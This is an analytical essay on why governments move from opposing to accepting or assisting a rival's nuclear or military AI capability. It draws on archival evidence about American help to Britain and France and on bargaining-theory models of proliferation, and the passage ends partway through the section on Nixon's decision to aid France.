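# When governments accept or assist a rival's independent military capability: the nuclear record and military AI

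## What it means to accept or assist a rival's capability

Governments that possess a powerful weapon usually try to stop other states from building one. Some later give up the attempt, and a few go on to help the state they had been obstructing, as the United States did with France. In April 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), which barred any public or private help that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of French nuclear warheads and missiles. Declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* show that President Nixon secretly approved technical help for French missiles in March 1971 and widened it in 1973.

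France was an American ally in both 1964 and 1971, and both governments saw the Soviet Union as a threat in both years, so neither the alliance nor the shared threat explains the reversal by itself. The question of what does explain it is topical again. For *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 specialists at American think tanks and universities, and 40 said that people in their circles often discuss whether Washington should let allies build nuclear weapons or help them do it. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question, since many armed forces want it and the United States and China hold most of the means to build it.

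### Opposition, acceptance and assistance

Opposition means any attempt to prevent, delay or weaken another actor's capability. The mildest form is refusing to sell or share. Stronger forms include diplomatic pressure, sanctions, export controls and sabotage, and the strongest is force. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iranian aircraft hit Iraq's Osiraq research reactor in 1980, causing little damage, and that Iraq raided Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr in 1984 and several other times.

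Acceptance begins when a government stops actively opposing a rival's capability but does not help it. Some of Chevreuil's interviewees called this "silent acquiescence", and she counts the American attitude to Israel's undeclared arsenal as a historical case. Acceptance is hard to observe because it consists of inaction. To outsiders, a government that has decided to tolerate a programme looks much like one that has run out of ways to stop it.

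Assistance means giving information, technology, materials or services that improve the other side's capability or make it safer. Accommodation means moving from opposition to acceptance or assistance.

These responses form a scale, and a government can choose different points on it for different technologies. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk explained that the 1964 order was meant to deny France an independent strategic nuclear force and, with equal care, to keep cooperating with France in everything else "as with any other friend and ally".

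Some assistance strengthens a force by making its missiles more reliable, more accurate or better able to survive defences. *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* authorised such help in 1975, covering basic missile design, guidance, propellants and protection against nuclear effects for a new generation of French missiles. Other assistance only lowers the chance of an accident or unauthorised use. The usual example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without authority from setting off a nuclear weapon. American officials who held safety talks with the French from 1972 had permission to explain the principles of such locks but not their details.

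A government may want the second kind without the first because it still wants to prevent an accident after failing to prevent the weapon. Feaver and Niou (1996) point out in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* that a policy of denying materials makes a state that defies it more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal.

In practice the two kinds of help overlap. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, Kissinger passed on Ford's decision to help France test its weapons underground, which would make testing safer and end French atmospheric tests. The same directive allowed American officials to share instruments and techniques that would improve the "efficacy" of the French test programme, and a state that learns more from its tests can presumably build better warheads. What the recipient can newly do is therefore a better guide to the kind of help given than the donor's stated purpose.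 Nixon's 1971 limit on missile aid to France came close to this test. According to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971), the aid was not to "provide France with a distinct new capability".

### Allies and adversaries as rivals

A rival here is any actor, even a friendly one, whose independent capability another actor resists. Under the 1964 order, Washington opposed new nuclear forces but exempted those that a state would assign to NATO, aim according to NATO plans and use only in the alliance's defence unless supreme national interests were at stake. Washington objected above all to the French force's independence.

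Hoell (2026) asks whether an ally's arsenal is an "Nth country problem", meaning one more state with the bomb, or a second centre of decision-making. Chevreuil discusses strategists of the 1950s, such as Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter, who grappled with the second idea. An adversary facing several independent nuclear commands has to guess the intentions of each, and the added uncertainty may help deter it.

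An adversary's arsenal offers no such benefit to the government that helps it, since the weapons may be aimed at that government. Adversaries can still have other reasons to cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews two relevant arguments. Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including its failures. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. Neither argument depends on friendship or a common enemy. American help to France is therefore weak evidence about what Washington would do for Beijing.

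The distinction between friends and rivals can change. Chevreuil's interviewees extended the word "friend" to Taiwan, Ukraine, Israel and some Gulf monarchies, and several warned that an ally might build a nuclear bomb because it no longer trusted the United States. Companies that develop AI can also be rivals, but they have no mutual defence treaties or armies, so evidence about states only partly applies to them.

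### Military AI, chips and export controls

AI systems are programs that learn from data how to do a task, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or writing computer code. Military AI is AI that armed forces or intelligence services use for intelligence, planning, command, cyber operations or weapons. Some of it is narrow, such as the software that lets a drone pick out its own target, while general models can do much more varied work. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, expects European armies to need advanced models to coordinate armed attacks with other measures across all domains of war, including land, sea and air.

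OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, draws the same distinction and argues that general systems may change international security more than specialised ones, and that the boundary between the two is blurring. The company sells general systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But if the conclusion is even partly right, a government cannot easily restrict a foreign army's AI without also restricting the AI used in that country's economy, because both may run on the same model.

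A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places the development of frontier models in only two jurisdictions, the United States and China. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also train general-purpose models, but it puts both below the frontier based on its estimates of the computing power they use.

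Developers make these models by passing enormous amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, the model's "weights", and repeatedly correcting the weights to improve the output. They need large numbers of specialised chips in data centres to do this, and more to run the finished model for its users. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* estimates that the United States and China together control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. A government that can withhold chips can therefore slow another country's AI without interfering with its laboratories.

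The legal instrument for this is the export control, a restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign states or persons. Exporters usually have to apply for a licence, which officials can refuse. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* describes how the United States first used these controls to keep advanced chips from rivals such as China, then extended them to AI models in June 2026. An export in this sense doesn't have to cross a border, and the June order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

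A leader's decision to help does not immediately result in help, so the date of a policy change depends on whether one looks at the decision or the delivery. Export controls on computers, which are older than AI, provide an example. Nixon loosened the limits on computer exports to France in 1971. In 1975 France wanted a powerful American computer, the CDC-7600, for designing warheads. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that officials were balking at the export licence because their guidance, including the order of 1964, still forbade the sale. Kissinger, then secretary of state, declined to ask the president for an exception.

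### Access and independence

An independent capability is one that its owner can build, use and maintain without another state's permission. Access is permission to use a capability that another state or company controls and can withdraw.

Suppose that one defence ministry runs a national command system on its own computers, holds its own copy of the system's AI model and employs engineers who can repair and retrain it. A second ministry sends its questions over a network to a model on an American company's servers. The second may well get better answers, but the supplier or its government can cut off its access, while the first can keep using its own copy. The Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that, after the American order of June 2026, the developer Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended two models for everyone until the Commerce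 Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

There are several degrees of independence between these two cases. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and a country that downloads such an "open-weight" model can use it without asking anyone, even if it could never have trained it. An article in Lawfare proposes that allied countries build permanent teams to adapt leading open-weight models and to "distil" capable ones (train smaller models to imitate them). But a country that needs a foreign licence to replace its chips may lose its independence as they wear out.

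Analysts disagree about how much independence a state needs. ICDS wants European countries to build an entire European AI industry so that they can use AI in defence without the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) holds that countries with little AI capability cannot realistically keep pace in training frontier models. It recommends assured access to other countries' models, together with a less capable fallback that the state can run itself.

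The distinction is essential, however, for judging a supplier's conduct. A government may give its allies generous access so that they do not seek independence, so the access does not show that it accepts their independence. Nuclear policy has long worked this way. Chevreuil describes a bargain in which the United States protects its allies with its nuclear weapons and they forgo their own; even where NATO members take part in nuclear missions, the United States keeps sole custody of the warheads.

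### Candidate conditions and the evidence for them

Seven conditions might explain why a government moves from opposition to acceptance or assistance.

- Prevention has failed, or the government believes that it has. Space Daily reports that Nixon concluded the United States could not stop the French programme and should use it as leverage. Such a conclusion rests on estimates of the programme's progress, which may be wrong.
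- Both sides face a shared adversary, a third state that each regards as a threat. Nixon and Kissinger assumed that a better French force would improve the American position against the Soviet Union.
- The two have alliance ties. These could work in either direction, since an ally has a claim to help but its protector can also threaten to withdraw protection.
- They share intelligence. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, relayed Nixon's permission to give France information on Soviet missile defences. Contact may also teach the helper about the rival's force, which was one reason American officials welcomed the safety talks.
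- The helper gains influence in return. Kissinger saw the real payment for American aid in the "basic orientation of French policy". The American arms control official William Foster had raised the opposite worry in 1965: an ally with its own deterrent has less need to listen.
- The risk of further spread is limited. President Kennedy feared that aid to France would make West Germany likelier to want the bomb, according to a letter that Burr (2011), in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, describes.
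- Domestic law allows the help, or leaves a way round. The Atomic Energy Act barred the transfer of warhead designs, so Kissinger discussed "negative guidance", in which American experts would only tell the French when they were on the wrong track.

Some of these conditions may decide whether help comes at all, and others, the law perhaps among them, only what form it takes.

No single kind of evidence can test all seven. Bargaining theory can show what a government with given aims would do, but not how often governments have those aims. Archives offer the closest evidence of motive because they preserve what officials told one another in private, but they open late and unevenly. French law keeps most of the French side closed, and even after interviewing over 100 former officials, the political scientist Richard Ullman dated the start of American aid to 1973, three years after Nixon's basic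 decision. Statistical comparisons guard against reading too much into one famous case. Gartzke and Kroenig justify such research by observing that policy makers have had little to go on but "precedent, anecdote, and intuition". But nuclear assistance is rare, and researchers can measure motives in a dataset only through stand-ins such as a common enemy. Models and war games of AI rivalry can cover situations that have not yet occurred, but their rules are invented and their players risk nothing. Interviews such as Chevreuil's record expert opinion, which can differ from policy. What governments and companies did with AI in 2025 and 2026 is direct evidence of their conduct, but the record is short, their reasons are mostly private, and much of it concerns access rather than independent capability. Nuclear lessons also apply imperfectly to AI. Instruments can detect a nuclear test from far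 away, whereas a government that tries to prevent another's AI capability may not know when it has failed. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the surprise over the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign of how hard it is to gauge a rival's progress in AI.

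## What bargaining theory predicts about when opposition ends

Bargaining theory treats a dispute between states as a negotiation in which either side can turn to force. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off than fighting. Theorists must explain why a government would attack a weapons programme, or obstruct it for years, when it could make a deal. One explanation is the commitment problem. A state that will become stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength later, so its rival may act first.

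### The commitment problem

In a hypothetical example, two states dispute a territory worth 100 a year. The stronger state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. Fighting is therefore worth 70 a year to the stronger state (80 per cent of 100, less 10) and 10 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 a year is better for both than war.

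Suppose that the weaker state will have a bomb next year, and that the bomb will give each side an even chance of winning a war. From then on the weaker state can expect 40 a year from fighting, so it will accept no less, and the stronger state can keep at most 60. Over four years, a war started now brings the stronger state 280, while peace brings it at most 270, with 90 in the first year and 60 in each of the next three.

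The weaker state would promise to leave its rival 80 a year permanently to avoid the war. But once it has the bomb, it will have no reason to settle for 20 when it could fight for 40, and both sides know this in advance. So the stronger state attacks, even though both would have preferred the deal and neither has lied or miscalculated.

The problem is milder between allies because they don't expect to fight each other. But an ally with its own arsenal still cannot credibly promise to keep listening to its protector.

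### Threat, power and protection

In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) build a theory of nuclear proliferation around the threat of preventive attack. They assume that security interests matter most, and they study the state that might build a bomb together with its adversaries and any allies. The state needs both willingness and opportunity. It is willing when the security it would gain is worth more than the programme's cost, which requires a serious threat. It has the opportunity when its adversaries cannot credibly threaten to attack the programme, because an attack would be worse for them than living with the bomb.

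Conventional military strength helps a state deter an attack on its nuclear programme, but it also reduces the state's need for a bomb. The weak states with the most to gain from a bomb are therefore the ones their adversaries can attack with little loss. Protection from allies likewise reduces the need for a bomb and makes an attack on the programme more dangerous for the attacker.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that states get the bomb only when they face a grave threat and either are strong compared with their adversaries or have an ally they consider unreliable. By their account, no weak state without a powerful protector has ever succeeded.

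The theory predicts that a protector is most likely to accept an ally's nuclear programme when the ally is strong and distrusts its protector, and the protector will not commit itself further. A protector can try to stop a programme by threatening to abandon the ally or by offering it more protection, such as troops, public pledges or conventional arms. Threats work on an ally that is too weak to manage alone; Debs and Monteiro give Taiwan as an example. A strong ally could finish the bomb without its protector, so only a better offer will stop it. The protector must then either promise more or let the ally go ahead.

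A protector may have good reasons not to commit itself further. Rapp-Hooper (2015), in *Absolute Alliances*, argues that a state extends a nuclear guarantee only to a partner with which it shares at least one adversary and has no unshared adversaries. She tests this statistically and in case studies, including the American decision to deny Israel a formal guarantee. If she is right, a shared adversary is not enough for a guarantee, and some allies will want a bomb for conflicts their protector would rather stay out of.

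Debs and Monteiro find no exceptions to the historical pattern behind their theory, but only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. They also argue that governments anticipate credible threats and give up, so the threats rarely need to be carried out or even stated. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a state that quietly drops its programme may have feared an attack or may have lost interest.

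### Uncertain progress and preventive war

A government deciding whether to attack a nuclear programme seldom knows how advanced it is. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) centres its model on this uncertainty. In the model, one state already has nuclear weapons and sees the other's efforts only imperfectly. In each round, the nuclear state either attacks or proposes a division of whatever the two dispute. The other state accepts or fights, and if there is peace, it decides whether to work on a bomb. That work involves technical hurdles, such as enriching uranium and making a warhead small enough to deliver, and luck affects how long each takes.

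The watching state usually does best to wait, because a war is sure to do it harm and would prevent little while the bomb seems distant. It attacks when it believes the bomb is imminent, either because it has hard intelligence or because so much time has passed that it dares not wait for any. In the second case it may attack a programme that has made hardly any progress. The state building the bomb may also be lucky and finish before the watching state notices. Two governments with unchanged interests can therefore end up in a justified war, a mistaken war or a peace between nuclear powers, depending largely on chance.

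Debs and Monteiro give surprise a smaller role. They argue that if an adversary would rather attack than accept a state's bomb, the state could get one only by building it in complete secrecy, which no state has ever done.

Bas and Coe find, counterintuitively, that policies that delay a programme may encourage proliferation, and that better monitoring may too. If the programme is slow, the watching state has less reason to suspect that the bomb is close and is less willing to attack. If the watching state trusts its intelligence, it can wait longer before attacking, which prevents some mistaken wars but may also give the state building the bomb time to finish.

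In this model, opposition ends as soon as the bomb exists. Bas and Coe prove in their online appendix that in every later round the first state offers terms that the new nuclear state will accept, and no war occurs. Similarly, in the territory example, once the weaker state is armed, the stronger one offers it 40 and keeps 60.

The result depends on treating the bomb as a single step, after which the balance of power stops shifting, but actual programmes keep growing. The historian Hal Brands notes in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of scholars' reviews, that the ability to deliver a weapon in wartime can come several years after the first test, which leaves time to limit the consequences. France first tested a bomb in 1960, and four years later the United States was still trying to hold back the development of French warheads and missiles.

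### Concessions in place of weapons

A government that cannot stop a programme by force can also offer the builder concessions in return for not proceeding. The political scientist William Spaniel explains in Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?* that concessions can often satisfy a builder with a credible threat to go ahead. A builder needs no concessions if it fears a preventive war or finds the programme too expensive to be worth it.

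The territory example can also show why the stronger state might pay its rival not to arm. Suppose war would cost the stronger state 30 a year instead of 10. Fighting is now worth only 50 to it, less than the 60 it could keep after its rival had armed, so it will not attack. The weaker state expects 40 a year once it has the bomb, but if the programme costs 5 a year, it nets only 35. Any offer between 35 and 40 therefore leaves both sides better off than if the weaker state built the bomb.

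The weaker state can keep its ability to build weapons, and this helps sustain the bargain. It can start the programme if the payments stop, and would lose them by starting it while they continue. The bargain requires the paying state to detect cheating. Spaniel concludes that anyone explaining proliferation must explain why bargaining failed.

Timing may be one reason that deals to stop a nuclear programme fail. In a 2018 article, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without it. Governments are most likely to reach one early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when they believe it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but it is also backed by a more severe threat, of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A builder that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue the programme. Some apparent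 determination to have a bomb may therefore be an attempt to get a better offer for giving it up.

A successful bargain of this kind leaves the rival without the capability, so the government has neither accepted nor assisted it. A government can make large concessions and still oppose the weapon as firmly as before.

### Great powers acting together

The United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries in most things, yet both worked against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) attributes this collusion to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted their alliances. By acting together, they could share the burden of enforcement and avoid the risk that one would restrain its allies while the other gained an advantage by letting its own arm.

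In the theory, the two superpowers form a cartel that coerces some states into compliance. They can do this only if most other states comply voluntarily under a "grand bargain". Brands points out that a state is more willing to forgo the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting one.

Coe and Vaynman examine how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the 1968 nonproliferation treaty, using a dataset of superpower reactions to states that did not join or comply. They infer that the treaty system has substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article in Maddux's collection, doubts their account of the treaty's origins. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the Soviet Union's achievement of strategic parity, which left both superpowers vulnerable and gave them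 a reason to stabilise Europe.

Either explanation implies that opposition is harder to sustain when great powers compete for influence over the same states. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* reaches a similar conclusion about suppliers of nuclear technology. It argues that fewer countries can obtain what they need when suppliers act as a cartel, and that suppliers find it harder to cooperate as great-power competition grows. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, argues that this cooperation has already begun to weaken. The brief is also advocacy, since it recommends renewed cooperation among the United States, Russia and China.

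A government's refusal to sell is less likely to stop a builder when another supplier is willing, and it may push the builder towards a competitor. Great-power rivalry can therefore end opposition even if no one has become less worried about the weapon.

### From opposition to assistance

Most of these models don't include the option of helping the builder, but in Feaver and Niou's the American government can condemn a programme, attack it or assist it. The choice depends on whether American preferences on proliferation are "purist or pragmatist", on the builder's size, friendliness and tolerance of risk, and on the stage of the programme, from before it has produced a weapon to full deployment. For a small enemy such as North Korea, Feaver and Niou add uncertainty about how far each side will go. North Korea wants an outcome in which no American government would attack, whatever that government's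 preferences, while the United States wants North Korea never to deploy.

A simpler calculation, invented for this text, shows how several conditions could combine. It uses four quantities:

- h is the harm that the rival's capability would do to the government.
- b is the benefit that the capability would bring against a shared adversary.
- k is the cost of opposition, including damage to relations with the builder.
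- p is the probability that opposition succeeds.

If the government accepts the capability, it suffers a net harm of h − b. If it opposes the capability, it loses k whether or not opposition succeeds, but suffers the net harm only if opposition fails. Opposition therefore reduces the expected net harm by p(h − b), so the government should oppose when p(h − b) > k.

| Situation | h | b | p | k | p(h − b) | Better choice |
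|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 4.8 | Oppose |
| Opposition becomes less likely to succeed | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.6 | Accept |
| The shared adversary becomes more important | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 | Accept |

Starting from the values in the first row, the government switches to acceptance if p falls below 0.375, b rises above 5, or k rises above 4.8. In each case, it can still regard the capability as harmful.

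A government that accepts a rival's capability must also decide whether to assist it. Let g be the influence the government gains by helping, and a its loss from helping, including leaked secrets, further spread and any added harm from a better weapon. The government does better by assisting than by only accepting when g > a. If g = 2 and a = 1, a government in either of the last two rows would also assist.

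At the starting point, the same offer of influence would not end opposition, because opposition is better than acceptance by 1.8 and assistance adds only 1 to acceptance. But if g rose to 3, assistance would add 2, and the government would go straight from opposing the programme to helping it, even though opposition still had a good chance of success and the shared adversary mattered no more than before. The prospect of influence can therefore end opposition by itself, without a period of silent toleration first.

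How a government behaves after accepting a rival's force should depend on why it accepted. A government that has only lost hope of preventing the force still sees a net harm of 8, so it should resume opposition if it finds a better tool. If it helps at all, it has reason to prefer safety measures to anything that strengthens the force. A government that accepts because a shared adversary has become more important sees a net harm of only 4 and may welcome a stronger force, but it should lose interest in helping if that adversary becomes less important.

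The calculation leaves out the builder's choices to speed up, hide its work or give up, each of which changes p. Debs and Monteiro add that states want nuclear weapons for survival and will sacrifice a great deal to get them, so a ban on supplies may only make the weapons harder to get without stopping the builder. The size of h also depends on which state opposes the builder. In one theory that Kroenig tests, states that can project military power over the builder have the most to lose.

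The model also leaves out bluffing, domestic politics and third countries. A builder may exaggerate its progress to make opposition look hopeless or to get a better deal, and an opponent may pretend to be readier for war than it is. Domestic politics can forbid the choice the model predicts, as when the Atomic Energy Act barred the sharing of American warhead designs. Third countries may treat one acceptance as a precedent, so a government that worries about them could sensibly oppose a programme that it has almost no chance of stopping.

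### Strategic costs or leaders' beliefs

All these models imply that different leaders in the same position would choose much the same policy, except where Feaver and Niou allow American preferences to vary. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues instead that leaders form beliefs about the consequences of nuclear proliferation before they take office, and that those beliefs strongly influence whether they consider using force against a programme. A president who expects a state to be cautious with nuclear weapons sees less reason to stop it from getting them than one who expects it to be reckless. Her cases include Kennedy and Johnson, who both faced China's programme.

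The dispute is hard to settle because someone who sees only the change of policy cannot tell whether the shared adversary became more important or a new president judged the harm differently. In the invented example, suppose a new president inherits the starting position but thinks the harm is 6 instead of 10. Opposing the programme now avoids a loss of only 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, but still causes a loss of 3. The president therefore accepts the programme, which is also what happened when the shared adversary became more important.

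In a related argument, Jacques Hymans explains why some leaders seek the bomb by how they conceive of their nation. Debs and Monteiro accept that psychology may matter, but reply that a leader's sense of threat must have some connection with the actual threat, and they expect the security environment to explain more. The reply is reasonable, but Debs and Monteiro themselves write that no state has acquired the bomb without "perceiving" its environment as highly threatening, and leader-centred scholars study perceptions. Hymans also writes about leaders who build weapons, so an answer to him does not settle how leaders treat other countries' programmes.

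If a new president receives the same intelligence estimates and has the same military options as the last one but reverses the policy, beliefs are the more likely cause. The strategic explanation gains support if one leader changes policy after new intelligence or a new threat, while holding the same general view of proliferation. Statements from before a leader took office are especially useful evidence, because a leader in power can adjust the stated reasons to fit the decision.

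American policy towards France does not clearly distinguish between the two explanations. Nixon had different views from Johnson, but he also faced a more advanced French programme, so either could explain his decision to help. Ford later approved further aid, and this continuity across presidents could support the strategic explanation, but it could also reflect the beliefs of Kissinger, who served both.

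## Archival evidence on allies: Britain and France

The United States refused Britain and France help for years before providing it to each of them. Declassified papers can show which of the seven candidate conditions changed when US policy changed. A condition already present during the refusal cannot by itself explain why the refusal ended.

### Britain loses American help and regains it

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which joined the British atomic project to the much larger American one. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, to use it against anyone else only with the other's consent, and to give third parties no information about it unless both agreed. British scientists then went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after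 the defeat of Japan.

By the end of July 1945, Roosevelt was dead, Churchill had lost an election, and few members of Congress had heard of either agreement. Early in 1946, while Congress was writing a law on atomic energy, the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada led to the arrest of a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project. On 1 August, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which historians usually call the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act made it a crime to pass atomic weapons data to any foreign country, including Britain.

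Despite the cut-off, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a few of his ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. Some of the scientists they relied on had learned the work at Los Alamos.

American officials still wanted Britain's share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which the two governments had been dividing. They also wanted release from the promise to seek British consent before using the bomb, which had angered senators who learned of it in 1947. In an informal arrangement of January 1948, known as the modus vivendi, Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have the whole Congo supply for two years. In return it received technical information in nine fields, but none on weapon design, which it wanted most.

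The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the American and British governments discussed combining their nuclear programmes. In February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist from the British team at Los Alamos, who had confessed to giving bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The talks collapsed. The Soviet bomb had given the two governments more reason to cooperate, but the Fuchs case suggested that secrets shared with Britain would reach Moscow.

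Britain tested an atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The United States could no longer prevent a British bomb, but its ban on sharing weapon designs lasted almost six more years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed allies to receive information only for training and defence planning.

President Eisenhower decided to seek an end to the ban in the autumn of 1957. Britain had begun testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific that May, but the first yields were disappointing. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to American cities. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, flew to Washington, and on 25 October Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test followed on 8 November, two weeks after the promise. Sputnik therefore explains the timing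 of Eisenhower's decision better than the British tests do, though the November test and another in April 1958 probably made it easier to persuade Congress.

On 2 July 1958 Eisenhower signed an amendment that let the United States share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day and began exchanging designs. In 1959 they extended the agreement to nuclear materials and some weapon parts. Because the law helped only an ally that had shown it could build the weapon alone, Congress could regard the help as saving an existing nuclear power time and money, while keeping the ban on sharing for everyone else. But the law also gave other allies that wanted the same help a reason to continue their own programmes.

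### Shared intelligence without shared weapons

On 5 March 1946, five months before Truman signed the McMahon Act, American and British signals-intelligence officials reached a secret agreement that became known as UKUSA. They agreed to exchange the foreign communications they intercepted and their codebreaking work, which made a wartime arrangement permanent.

Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States did not exempt it from the American cut-off in nuclear cooperation. For twelve years, the two countries exchanged intercepted messages while American law forbade the exchange of bomb designs. The Fuchs case ended their atomic talks, but the intelligence partnership continued.

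The difference may lie in who controlled each exchange. Officials ran signals intelligence in secret, and no act of Congress stopped them from sharing it, whereas Congress had taken control of atomic data. Britain could also offer skilled codebreakers and listening stations around the world, while many Americans doubted that they had much to learn from British bomb designers.

The French case suggests that intelligence ties were not necessary either. France never belonged to UKUSA, and it received American information on Soviet missile defences only after the United States had begun to help with French missiles. According to the Wilson Center collection, the American defence attaché in Paris, Vernon Walters, had supplied some of this information by February 1973. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an aide to Kissinger, thought that this had created "momentum" for wider help. Shared intelligence was therefore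 part of the American help to France, and perhaps a step towards more.

### McNamara's criticism and the sale of Polaris

Washington did not welcome independent nuclear forces, even after the 1958 agreement. In a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that small national nuclear forces operating independently were dangerous and expensive, quickly became obsolete and were not a credible deterrent. He soon explained that he had not meant the British bombers, because their commanders coordinated plans with the American air force.

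Britain was counting on an American missile called Skybolt to keep its nuclear bombers useful. Late in 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel it because of its cost and poor test results. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December and persuaded him to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead. Britain would build the submarines to carry them and supply its own warheads. Kennedy thus agreed to prolong a national nuclear force six months after his defence secretary had publicly criticised such forces.

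In return, Macmillan agreed to assign the submarines to NATO except when Britain's supreme national interests were at stake. This let Britain fire its missiles alone in an extreme emergency, while Washington could otherwise treat the force as part of the alliance. The 1964 White House order used much the same terms to describe the new nuclear forces that the United States would not oppose.

The Polaris sale also made Britain dependent on an American supplier. In *Nuclear Reactions*, Bell (2021) finds that Britain used its nuclear weapons partly to act more independently of the United States. But the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, in *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (WMD Junction), judges that France's force remained more independent in technology, industry and operation than Britain's ever was. If he is right, assistance can strengthen a force while making its owner less independent, so a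 government that dislikes that independence has a reason to help.

Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms immediately after Nassau. President de Gaulle rejected the offer in January 1963 because France wanted a force outside anyone else's command.

### Why Washington refused France

Eisenhower had been willing to share nuclear weapons technology with France. According to the Wilson Center essay on the documents, he understood the French wish to depend less on American protection, but the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, preferred to "drag" his feet. Proposals in 1960 to loosen the law for France ran into opposition, even though France tested its first bomb that February.

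Some opponents thought that a French force could start an arms race in Western Europe or even trigger a nuclear war, and Tertrais writes that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations feared being drawn into such a war. Kennedy also feared a German bomb, a concern that Burr reports officials had already raised under Eisenhower. Quarrels with Paris over the organisation of NATO added to the resistance. Under Kennedy, some Pentagon officials were interested in helping France, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk strongly resisted them.

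The 1964 order turned this resistance into instructions for the agencies that controlled exports. It covered equipment sales, joint research and exchanges between private companies, including those through third countries. It also barred any help that would identify the United States as a major supplier or collaborator, so officials had to consider how a sale would look as well as what it would do for the French programme. Rusk wrote that the order only gave departments an authoritative statement of existing policy.

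Even then, the refusal was not total. In late 1964 France was waiting for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium under a 1959 agreement, and Rusk urged the White House to deliver it. He agreed with the Atomic Energy Commission that the uranium would make little difference to the French programme. Refusing it, he argued, would look like breaking an American promise and would imply that France no longer contributed to the common defence. Alliance ties could therefore win France an exception for something of little military value, but they did not change the policy.

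In 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military structure, in which allied officers plan and command together, but kept it in the North Atlantic Treaty. He also expelled the alliance's headquarters from Paris. A 1989 American government statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, described a 1961 agreement to exchange classified information with France on training, planning and the operation of delivery systems. Washington suspended the agreement after the withdrawal.

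The wider sequence nonetheless shows that military integration was neither necessary nor sufficient for nuclear help. The White House issued its ban while France still belonged to the integrated structure. Nixon lifted part of the ban after France had been outside it for years, and France stayed outside throughout the period of secret help that followed.

Treaty membership cannot explain the timing, but it may still have been a requirement. Tertrais thinks that, apart from Britain, only France could have received such help, because it was America's only other formal ally with nuclear weapons. The British and French cases cannot test that claim, since both countries were treaty allies.

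### Nixon's decision and the first help

Nixon wanted better relations with France and met de Gaulle, whom he greatly admired, on his first trip abroad as president. In April 1969 the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, asked Kissinger whether the two presidents had discussed military cooperation. Kissinger said they had not, but that the administration would consider the question on its merits. He and Healey agreed to tell each other about any French approach. So nuclear help to France was a possibility within three months of Nixon's inauguration, before the French had asked for any.

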